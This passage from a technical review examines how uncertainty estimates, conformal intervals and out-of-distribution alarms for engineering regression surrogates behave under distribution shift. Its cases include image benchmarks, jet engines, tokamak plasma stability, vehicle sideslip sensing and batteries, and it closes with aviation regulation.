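The intervals performed worse on unfamiliar images than the averages for the synthetic datasets suggest. In the chair test with missing tails, two thirds of the test angles lie inside the training range if the angles are evenly spread. If the intervals covered those angles at the normal rate and missed all the others, overall coverage would be 60%. The five methods achieved 61% to 66%, so their intervals covered at most about a fifth of the unfamiliar angles. When the middle range was missing instead, the same calculation gives 18% to 45% coverage of the unfamiliar angles, which suggests that gaps inside the data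 do less damage than extrapolation.

On the cell nuclei, the conformal intervals did much better than the ensemble with variance outputs, even though they cannot adapt to the image. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this. One clue is that only 0.1% of the images from the new hospital exceeded the 95th percentile of the predicted variance, a threshold that about 5% of familiar images exceed by construction. The single network's variance output was apparently lower on unfamiliar images, and nothing in its training loss prevents this.

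### Withholding doubtful predictions

If a network cannot give a reliable interval for every image, it can leave the doubtful ones for a person to judge, which is called selective prediction. Gustafsson and colleagues gave each image an uncertainty score and withheld the prediction if the score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores for familiar held-out images. They then measured coverage on the remaining predictions.

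They compared the single network's predicted variance with two scores based on its internal features: a fitted density and the distance to the nearest training examples. The density score did best overall. The table gives coverage after withholding and, in brackets, the share of predictions kept.

| Target | No withholding | By predicted variance | By feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, tails | 54% | 69% (69%) | 89% (54%) |
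| Cell count, gap | 66% | 65% (97%) | 89% (49%) |
| Heart volume | 73% | 75% (69%) | 75% (71%) |
| Skin lesion area | 80% | 80% (78%) | 82% (85%) |
| Cell nuclei area | 59% | 59% (99.9%) | 60% (91%) |
| Building area | 70% | 73% (71%) | 77% (65%) |

Predicted variance barely helped except on the cell counts with missing tails. On the counts with a missing middle, it withheld only 3% of the images, although about half of all the images had counts that never occurred in training.

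Variance is also at a disadvantage in this test because it already sets the width of the interval. A prediction with a large variance gets a wide interval, which is more likely to contain the target, so withholding it can lower the coverage of the rest. This happened with ensemble spread on the heart images. Withholding the 31% of predictions with the most spread reduced coverage from 80% to 76%, so the withheld intervals had covered about 87% of their targets. Those predictions may still have had the largest errors, so an operator who cares about errors could gain from withholding them.

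Feature density worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images. For the cell counts with missing tails, it withheld 46% of the images, close to the half with unfamiliar counts, and the remaining intervals covered 89% of their targets. On the heart images, it withheld 29%, and coverage rose by only two points. The withheld intervals covered about 68% of their targets and the rest covered 75%, so the score hardly separated bad intervals from good ones.

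Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need better density models than the simple ones they fitted to the features, but leave the question open. Changing the number of components in the density model, the number of neighbours or the distance measure made no consistent difference. Those variants are all simple too, so the results don't rule out the need for a better density model.

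The make-up of the test sets probably matters as well. Half of the images in the cell test are ordinary, so a good detector can keep them and discard the others. In the heart test, the network was trained on hearts at their smallest volume and tested on hearts at their largest. The change affects every image, so a perfect detector would withhold every prediction. Some of the errors may also occur on images that look familiar. A full small heart may look much like a contracted large one, and a network trained mostly on small volumes will tend to predict too low when an image is ambiguous, a bias that a better density model would not correct.

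### Why conformal intervals lose their guarantee

Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee of coverage, yet it covered only 60% of the heart volumes. The guarantee is based on how errors rank by size. Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 battery readings that the network has not trained on and sorts the absolute errors of its predictions. If the 90th smallest error is 3.3 percentage points, every interval is the prediction ± 3.3 points. When a new reading comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true charge.

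This argument holds for any network, even a poor one, and for any distribution of its errors. But it requires the 100 readings to be exchangeable, which means that they would be just as probable in any other order. Independent readings from a single source are exchangeable, but 99 summer readings followed by a winter one are not. If the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation doubles in winter, the interval of ± 3.3 covers only 59% of the targets. The summer errors provide no information about how much wider the interval should be.

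Gustafsson and colleagues corrected every method's intervals on familiar images, so all the methods relied on the assumption that new images would resemble those. They warn that a coverage guarantee can give a false sense of security when nobody checks its assumption. *SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel-strength prediction that holds out whole data sources, adds that a wide interval is weak evidence of correct coverage on a new source.

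Exchangeability can fail even without a new environment. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) predicts the remaining life of jet engines from sensor readings, with a target coverage of 95%. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 96% of the targets on new engines when whole engines were set aside for calibration, but 90% when random readings were set aside, so that the same engines appeared in training and calibration. The model, a set of decision trees, makes smaller errors on engines it has trained on, which makes the intervals too narrow for new ones. An engineer with logs from 20 batteries should likewise set aside whole batteries for calibration.

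### Engineering data beyond the training range

The engine data belong to a larger benchmark, in which Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. The mildest level is a random split. At the middle level, the test data are concentrated at one end of some physical variable but still overlap with the training data. At the hardest level, the test and training data don't overlap in five of the datasets. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old predict the strength of older concrete, and models trained on a power plant's output in cooler weather predict its output in the hottest quarter of hours. In the other two datasets, the relation between inputs and target changes, in one because jet engines develop a new type of fault and in the other because an air-quality sensor enters its first winter.

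At the hardest level, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. An ensemble of five networks with variance outputs covered 96% of the targets on random splits, 91% at the middle level and 60% at the hardest. The 91% is an average, and in the worst subgroup of each dataset the ensemble covered only 81%. The failures that Gustafsson and colleagues found in images therefore also occur with short lists of physical measurements, which are closer to a virtual sensor's inputs.

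At the hardest level, the ensemble's wider intervals still usually marked the worse predictions. The rank correlation between interval width and actual error had a median of 0.65 across the datasets. However, the intervals were too narrow. Lawal and colleagues suggest that rescaling them might recover some of the lost coverage, but they did not test this.

Gaussian processes had the highest coverage, but their average interval was more than half as wide as the target's entire range. On a dataset about the wear of a ship's gas turbine, a Gaussian process with default settings covered every target, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's range, too wide to be useful to an operator. Choosing the settings on held-out training data reduced coverage on this dataset but raised it sharply on another. Across the neural networks and other models that Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvement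 on held-out training data did not predict improvement at the hardest level.

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a conformal method for shifted inputs. It weights each calibration example by the ratio of its input's density in the new data to its density in the old data, so examples that resemble the new inputs count more. If this ratio is known and the relation between input and target has not changed, the coverage guarantee holds again.

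The weights also show when the method has too little evidence. Suppose there are 99 calibration readings with a weight of 1 each and a new reading with a weight of 10. The calibration readings make up only 91% of the total weight, so even the largest error among them falls short of the 95% point. The method then returns an infinite interval, which in practice means withholding the prediction.

In the benchmark, the weighted method withheld 85% of predictions at the hardest level and 98% on the five datasets without overlap. Withholding a prediction is reasonable where there is no evidence, but an operator then needs another way to decide. The few remaining predictions were not always safe. For older concrete, the method gave intervals for 3% of the cases, about eight in each run, and those intervals covered 67% of their targets.

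Better estimates of the weights would not solve the problem. At the middle level, Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six datasets. The method withheld 28% of predictions with those weights and 26% with estimated ones. It withheld so many because a few calibration examples carried most of the weight.

A change in the relation between input and target is harder to detect than an unfamiliar input. In the air-quality data, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the training range on any one channel, so range checks would have raised few alarms. Yet the ensemble's monthly coverage from December to March was 77% to 84%. The weighted method withheld 68% of these predictions and covered 95% of the rest, so the combinations of channel values had evidently changed. But if only the sensor's response to the gas changes and its readings look the same as before, no score computed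 from the inputs can detect the change. The engineer then needs some true gas concentrations to compare with the predictions.

### Newer methods

Methods published in 2025 and 2026 have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2025) first train a network to predict the mean, then a separate variance network on the squared errors, and finally a Bayesian network or an ensemble that treats this variance as fixed. On eight datasets from the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, their ensemble had a higher average log-likelihood than an ordinary ensemble with variance outputs, and better coverage on the shifted datasets.

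The remaining failures are severe. For chair angles, the log-likelihood of Yi and Bessa's ensemble was −0.09 without a shift and −71 when the tails were missing from training, so many errors were still far larger than the predicted standard deviation. The ordinary ensemble scored −93 under the same shift. Yi and Bessa also found that aleatoric uncertainty rose with epistemic uncertainty under shift, when only the epistemic part should have risen. An engineer who relied on the split between them could mistake an unfamiliar image for a noisy one.

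*Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) avoids features learned from the training data. It passes each image through fixed wavelet filters, which respond to patterns of different sizes and directions, and fits a Gaussian process to the results. Training used 1,000 images per dataset. On images of cell nuclei from a new hospital, the method had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 0.82, compared with 11.00 for an ensemble of five networks. A baseline that gives every image an interval of the same width scored 1.33, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were less useful than a constant width.

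Much of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process. On the skin lesions, an ensemble trained on the same wavelet features scored 18.6, while the Gaussian process scored 1.34 with its best settings. Fichera and colleagues present their method as a baseline for judging more complex ones. Training networks from scratch on 1,000 images puts the ensemble at a disadvantage, so the comparison is weaker evidence about networks trained on ten times as much data.

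*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) changes the prior, the distribution that a Bayesian network assigns to its weights before it sees any targets. Normally a new input has no effect on the weights, but in this method the prior depends on the new input as well as the training inputs. Suppose humidity hardly varied while an engineer collected the battery data. The training data then cannot separate the effect of humidity from the model's constant term. That distinction matters when a new reading comes from a very different humidity, and the method adjusts the prior in response to the reading.

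The epistemic variance of an ordinary Bayesian linear model already grows with the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the example does not show that a new prior is necessary. Slavutsky and Blei have a better argument against relying on distance alone. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes can stay accurate far from it, whereas one trained only at the extremes can fail in between, even though both receive unfamiliar inputs. Their method is meant to learn which changes in the inputs matter for prediction.

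To learn this, it needs examples of shifted inputs. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small samples from the training data, some of which differ from the whole by chance. Such samples can imitate a new mixture of familiar conditions, but they cannot include conditions missing from the training data, such as winter readings when all the data came from summer. In one simulated extrapolation, where the target noise grew with the input, their method was the only one of the four tested that captured the growth. The regression tests on real data used a linear model and three small datasets on house prices, concrete and wine. The method had the lowest prediction error, or close to it, on all three. The tests did not measure coverage, so they do not show whether the intervals would keep their coverage at a new hospital.

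*Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026) avoids the problem by taking its calibration examples from the new setting. One of its tests uses the heart images, with a network trained on contracted hearts and intervals calibrated on full ones. The calibration and test images are exchangeable, so the guarantee applies again, but this requires first measuring the true volumes of some full hearts.

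## Alarms in engineering models

A warning signal becomes an alarm when an engineer sets a threshold and decides what to do with predictions whose signal exceeds it. The engineer usually has plenty of readings from normal operation and few or none from the faults that might occur, so they have to set the threshold from normal data. For example, a threshold at the 99th percentile of the signal on held-out normal data gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but the share of faults the alarm will catch is still unknown.

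Setting an alarm threshold at a high percentile requires enough normal cases. An engineer with only 42 can use the largest of their values, and the next normal case then has a 1 in 43 chance of exceeding it. This false-alarm rate of 2.3% is the lowest that 42 cases can guarantee.

A system needs a fallback for the predictions it flags. In a design study, the engineer can run the slow physics code that the network approximates. A vehicle can switch to a backup sensor or a simpler model, and a person in a control room can decide what to do. Engineers judge the system by the predictions it does not flag, because people act on those without a further check.

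Suppose the battery network makes 10,000 predictions, 9,000 for familiar inputs and 1,000 for unfamiliar ones. Its 90% intervals cover 90% of the familiar targets and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, or 87% of all targets. An alarm fires on 1% of the familiar inputs and 40% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 400 | 490 |
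| Kept | 8,910 | 600 | 9,510 |
| Kept and covered, if the alarm ignores errors | 8,019 | 360 | 8,379 |
| Kept and covered, if the alarm favours errors | 8,019 | 500 | 8,519 |

If the flagged unfamiliar predictions are no worse than the other unfamiliar ones, coverage of the kept predictions is 88.1%, hardly better than with no alarm. If 300 of the 400 flagged intervals fail to contain their targets, coverage rises to 89.6%. The two alarms detect unfamiliar inputs equally well, so an engineer cannot judge from the detection rate alone how much an alarm will help.

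The balance also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the same alarm fires on 99 familiar inputs and 40 unfamiliar ones. About 71% of its warnings are then false, and an operator may start to ignore them.

### A test on plasma stability

Vakhshouri (2026), in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates*, tested this procedure on a problem from fusion energy. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The pressure rises steeply just inside the plasma's edge, and if the rise is too steep, small disturbances there grow. Physics codes take minutes to hours to calculate the growth rate from an equilibrium, a description of the plasma's shape, pressure and magnetic field. A surrogate, a network trained to imitate such a code, takes milliseconds. But a company designing a new tokamak will need predictions for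 equilibria unlike those in the surrogate's training data.

The main test used KARHU, a public dataset of 38,879 equilibria resembling those of the European tokamak JET, with growth rates between 0 and 0.59. Vakhshouri trained an ensemble of five networks and put a conformal interval of constant width around its prediction. To create a shift, Vakhshouri trained and calibrated the ensemble on the 70% of equilibria with the lowest triangularity, a measure of how strongly the plasma's cross-section is D-shaped, and tested it on the other 11,664. Vakhshouri fixed the main hypotheses and their pass criteria before seeing any results.

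With a random split, the 90% intervals covered 89.9% of the targets and extended 0.016 on either side of the prediction. Under the shift in shape, coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.3%, and the average error rose from 0.0083 to 0.0106. Vakhshouri's prediction that coverage would fall below 85% narrowly failed because the shift was milder than expected. Weighting the calibration cases gave infinite intervals for 99.7% of the new shapes. The same method withheld most predictions in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues.

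Vakhshouri set the thresholds for ensemble spread and Mahalanobis distance at their 99th percentiles on familiar equilibria. For detecting the new shapes, spread had an AUROC of 0.63 and distance had an AUROC of 0.73. But for detecting predictions whose intervals missed the target, spread had an AUROC of 0.86, and 92% of the cases it flagged were misses.

Despite that precision, the spread alarm fired on only 2% of the new shapes. About 15% of their intervals missed, so the alarm caught roughly one miss in eight. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, and the 99th percentile was too high to catch most of the misses. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

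The distance alarm flagged 22% of the new shapes, and adding the spread alarm raised that share only to 22.7%. The combined false-alarm rate was 1.9%. When every case flagged by either alarm was sent to the physics code, the intervals covered 92.5% of the targets in the remaining cases. These figures imply that, out of 10,000 equilibria with new shapes, 2,270 would go to the physics code, including about 890 of the 1,470 misses. The other 580 misses would remain among the 7,730 predictions kept.

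Running the physics code takes the most time. Running 2,270 simulations one after another would take about 26 days if each took 17 minutes, the median for another code in the study. Vakhshouri did not plan the routing analysis in advance, so the 92.5% figure is weaker evidence than the pre-registered results.

Intervals of constant width covered about 95% of the targets for stable and nearly stable plasmas but only 78.4% for growth rates above 0.2, the strongly unstable cases that a designer most needs to avoid. Calibrating separately within ranges of the predicted growth rate raised coverage of these unstable cases to 88.4%. It also made the intervals narrower near the stability limit and wider for unstable plasmas.

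### Recalibrating on about thirty cases

Instead of routing, an engineer can simulate a few equilibria of the new shape and calibrate the intervals on those. Vakhshouri repeated this with 200 random draws for each number of cases.

| New cases | Average coverage | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | ±0.055 |
| 30 | 90.3% | ±0.026 |
| 100 | 90.4% | ±0.024 |

With ten cases, the conformal rule sets the width from the largest of the ten errors, so a single odd case can make every interval too wide. With thirty, it uses the third-largest error. That is why the width halves between 10 and 30 cases and hardly changes after that.

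An unlucky draw can still leave the intervals too narrow. In the worst 5% of the 30-case draws, coverage was about 82% or lower, close to the theoretical threshold of 80%. With 100 cases, that threshold should rise to about 85%. The extra simulations therefore help protect against a bad draw, which the engineer would have no way to notice. Vakhshouri's conclusion that 100 cases add little is right about the interval width but overlooks this protection.

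The thirty cases must be a random sample. If the engineer picks the cases on which the networks disagree most, those cases are no longer exchangeable with the rest, and the conformal guarantee does not apply. The engineer can still use ensemble spread to choose further cases to simulate for training. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023), engineers have typically used the uncertainty of Gaussian processes to choose the next simulation rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs.

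The gain from guided selection was small in the plasma test. Vakhshouri measured how many simulations it took to close half of the gap between the original model's error and that of a model trained on 6,999 new equilibria. Guided selection needed 107 simulations, 10% fewer than the 119 needed by random selection. The pre-registered target was a 30% reduction.

### Real tokamaks and a withdrawn result

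Vakhshouri also tested a surrogate trained on KARHU with the equilibria of five real or planned tokamaks, and its checks rejected all five. For DIII-D, an American machine, every overall quantity such as size, field and current was inside the training range, so a check of those ranges would have accepted it. But the surrogate's five networks disagreed because of the pressure profile, and their spread was 0.053, above the threshold of 0.030. At one point between the centre and the edge, DIII-D's pressure was 32% of its central value, while 95% of the training equilibria had at least 59% there.

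There is some evidence that the rejection was right for one of these tokamaks, SPARC. Vakhshouri had growth rates for many SPARC equilibria from a different physics code, BOUT++, and the surrogate tended to rank them in reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.52.

The two signals ranked in the opposite order on a second surrogate, which was trained on BOUT++ results for essentially one plasma geometry. Ensemble spread flagged all three tokamaks that were missing from the training data and none of three equilibria that were in it. For JET, one of the flagged tokamaks, the surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11, while BOUT++ gave 1.81. Mahalanobis distance flagged all six cases, including the three from the training data, because nearly all of that data had the same geometry. Vakhshouri acknowledges that six cases are only a demonstration, but they show why an engineer has to test each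 signal on each new model.

The same surrogate then screened 42 operating points against many different limits on the growth rate. A point was accepted if its whole interval lay below the limit, rejected if the whole interval lay above it, and sent to BOUT++ otherwise. The scan took about two seconds, compared with 12 hours for BOUT++. None of the 289 decisions to accept or reject was wrong, but they reused the same 42 points, so they amount to far fewer than 289 independent tests.

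An earlier conference abstract by Vakhshouri reported a rank correlation of 0.69 between ensemble spread and error, but Vakhshouri could not reproduce it. One of the five networks had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all five trained, the correlation on familiar inputs was about zero. An unfinished network could produce such a correlation by itself, because it disagrees with the others most where the target is hard to learn. The corrected result is compatible with the AUROC of 0.86, which came from new shapes and a different dataset, because spread can be useless for ranking errors on familiar inputs and still identify the largest errors under a shift.

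The only author, Vakhshouri, works for dataquanta, which funded the study and developed one of the surrogates in it. The analysis code and pre-registration are available only on request. However, the paper reports several failures that marketing material would leave out. For example, a finer grid at the plasma's edge reduced the error of the company's own network by 4%, not the predicted 10%. Another group could repeat the main test because KARHU is public. Until one does, the routing figures are best read as a promising first result.

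### Checking the output, not the input

An alarm can also use the prediction itself. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) trained networks to predict the temperature across a flat region from four random numbers that shape its heat source. The networks had no variance output. They were accurate on average, but the best network's worst error was 15.6 times its mean error. In a separate test with a less variable heat source, the case with the largest error had a true peak temperature of 783 K, which was 17 K above the hottest training case. The network's prediction exceeded the training maximum by only 5.7 K.

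Wade and Teferra compared two ways to flag cases where the network's prediction may have a large error. One checks whether the four input numbers lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The other checks whether the predicted peak temperature is higher than any the network predicts for its training cases. The largest errors consistently occurred in cases with an unusually high predicted temperature, but inputs outside the hull did not necessarily lead to large errors.

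Four unusual input values can still produce a moderate heat source. Checking the output takes this into account, unlike a score based on the inputs alone, and needs only one comparison.

The check works only if the network extrapolates at least partly, because a network whose output levelled off at its training maximum would never exceed the threshold. The check is also of little use to a battery operator, since a thermometer error that shifts the estimated charge from 62% to 66% produces an output within the normal range.

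Wade and Teferra tried to reduce the extreme errors by giving unusual training cases more weight. With 200 training cases and a heat source that produced a wide range of temperatures, this lowered the largest training error from 16 K to 7 K but raised the largest test error from 77 K to 97 K. Adding data worked much better. Going from 100 to 400 training cases cut the largest test error from 293 K to 29 K. Simulating a flagged case is therefore useful for two reasons, because the result replaces a bad prediction and can then be used as training data to improve the network.

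*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* by Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) describes a system that designs laser pulses to compress a fuel pellet until it fuses. A generator proposes a pulse for a desired outcome, and a surrogate trained on simulations predicts what the pulse would achieve. The surrogate's error was weakly correlated with the pulse's distance to the nearest training pulse, with a rank correlation of 0.353. The researchers conclude that the surrogate's accuracy declines smoothly as pulses differ more from the training data and does not break down in the region they use.

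The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The error in this analysis is the difference between the desired outcome and the surrogate's own prediction, so a pulse can have no error even if the surrogate's prediction is badly wrong. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues warn that a generator could exploit such mistakes. The generated pulses were also not very novel. In a sample of 5,000, their average distance to the training data was 0.705, slightly less than the 0.713 for ordinary test pulses.

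In the real simulator, the generated pulses had an average error of 2.07%, close to the surrogate's estimate of 1.93%. The surrogate was therefore reliable on average near its training data. The mild correlation also comes from this region, so it cannot show how fast the error would grow far outside it.

### A variance alarm in a car

*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Machine Learning in Virtual Sensors for Vehicle Sideslip Angle Estimation* (Kalyanasundaram, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2025) tests an alarm on measurements from a real car. The sideslip angle is the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. Stability control depends on it, but the sensors that measure it directly are too expensive for production cars. Five drivers recorded five hours of data in a small car, driving slaloms, lane changes and tight turns on a test track. The network takes two seconds of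 nine onboard signals, such as steering angle and wheel speeds, and outputs a t-distribution for the sideslip angle.

The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the predicted variance on validation data, so the alarm should go off on about a tenth of ordinary predictions. Above the threshold, the system blends the network's estimate with that of a physics model, giving the physics model more weight as the variance grows. The physics model is a simple geometric model up to 20 km/h and a wheel-speed-based filter above that. The published formula for the weight allows only values of 1 or more, which would rule out blending, so it probably contains a misprint.

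Blending cut the largest error from 8.23° to 2.38° but barely changed the average error, which went from 0.16° to 0.15°. The predicted variance was very high where the network made its largest error, so it worked as a warning signal there. But a standard version of the network, without a variance output, had a largest error of only 3.04°. Much of the improvement therefore came from correcting a weakness that the standard network didn't have.

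The blend also made some predictions worse. In hard cornering above 20 km/h, the average error rose from 0.20° to 0.34°, because the physics model used at those speeds had an average error of 0.48°. Relying on a backup model when a prediction is doubtful helps only where the backup is more accurate. Kalyanasundaram and colleagues avoided the problem by training a small network to combine all the estimates and their uncertainties. This network had an average error of 0.15° in the same conditions and a largest error of 1.79° overall.

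The tests did not include added sensor faults. A faulty wheel-speed sensor would be a harder test because the network and the backup filter both use the wheel speeds, so the fault could corrupt both the prediction and its replacement.

### Transformers, batteries and engines

Ramirez and colleagues added noise to four days of temperature and load readings from a transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain. Noise of 2%, 4% and 6% of each signal's maximum raised their network's aleatoric uncertainty. They did not report the prediction error at each noise level, so readers cannot tell whether the uncertainty rose enough to match it. The network's inputs are position and time, and the measurements enter through the training loss, so the noise was probably present in training, unlike the noise of a sensor that fails later.

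In the two examples that Ramirez and colleagues examined, the epistemic uncertainty tracked the prediction errors across heights in the transformer. But it ranged from about 0.001 to 0.016, while the aleatoric uncertainty ranged from 0.10 to 1.4, so the pattern disappeared in the total. An alarm with separate thresholds for the two uncertainties would keep the information that a single threshold on the total would lose.

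A predicted variance can be used without a threshold, as in battery monitoring. *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell* (2026) uses field data from a second-life battery, which is built from cells already used elsewhere. The method estimates charge by adding up the current, then corrects the estimate by comparing measured and predicted voltage. The voltage model's Gaussian-process variance grows where the model is uncertain, for instance beyond the range of its data, and the correction then gets less weight. According to the paper, this makes extrapolation visible in the estimate.

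Suppose the running estimate of the charge has a variance of 4, and the charge inferred from the voltage has the same variance. The filter then moves the estimate halfway towards the inferred charge. If the variance of the inferred charge grows to 36, the filter moves the estimate only a tenth of the way. The estimate then depends mainly on the summed current, whose errors accumulate, so this can work only for short periods of doubt about the inferred charge.

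A backup model can be more stable under noise than the main model but less accurate. In *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction*, noise of 5 percentage points in the battery's state raised the average error of a simple circuit model only from 128.0 to 129.2 millivolts. A hybrid of the circuit model and a network was more sensitive to the noise but had the lowest error at every noise level tested. An alarm that switched from the hybrid to the circuit model as soon as the noise rose would therefore have made the predictions worse.

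For each model, Brandt and colleagues find the lowest fault severity at which it does no better than always predicting the training average. An alarm has to fire before faults become that severe, but their benchmark measures only errors, so whether a variance or distance alarm would do so is still unknown. The benchmark also shows that training can make an alarm less urgent. Three methods, including one that hides whole sensors at random during training, made a fragile network about as robust as the best models, although each reduced its accuracy on clean data.

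In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, Sharma (2025) reports that 95% intervals from a learned variance covered 93.5% to 95.2% of the targets on simulated jet engines. This is good calibration, but it doesn't show how the intervals would behave with a failing sensor or a new type of engine fault. A new fault type was among the hardest tests in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues.

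### What aviation regulators ask for

Machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, requires developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a machine-learning component is supposed to work. Developers also have to show that their data represent this domain and that their tests leave no gaps in it. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, covers out-of-distribution inputs and the validation of uncertainty estimates as parts of a safety assessment. It also discusses runtime monitoring for a system that detects other aircraft visually.

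A list of permitted ranges is a weak form of such a domain. DIII-D's equilibrium would have passed a range check, and so would a thermometer reading of 25 °C when the true temperature is 15 °C. To catch these cases, a monitor has to check combinations of inputs, such as the shape of a profile or the difference between two sensors.

European rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. EASA published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which works through the design of a collision-avoidance system, still refers to EASA's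 requirements as future ones.

For road vehicles, Kalyanasundaram and colleagues present their uncertainty estimates as a way to monitor a virtual sensor in line with ISO 21448. The standard covers hazards that arise without a component failure, such as when a vehicle performs a manoeuvre missing from the network's training data. Their test did not include a broken wheel-speed sensor, which is a different hazard because a component has failed.
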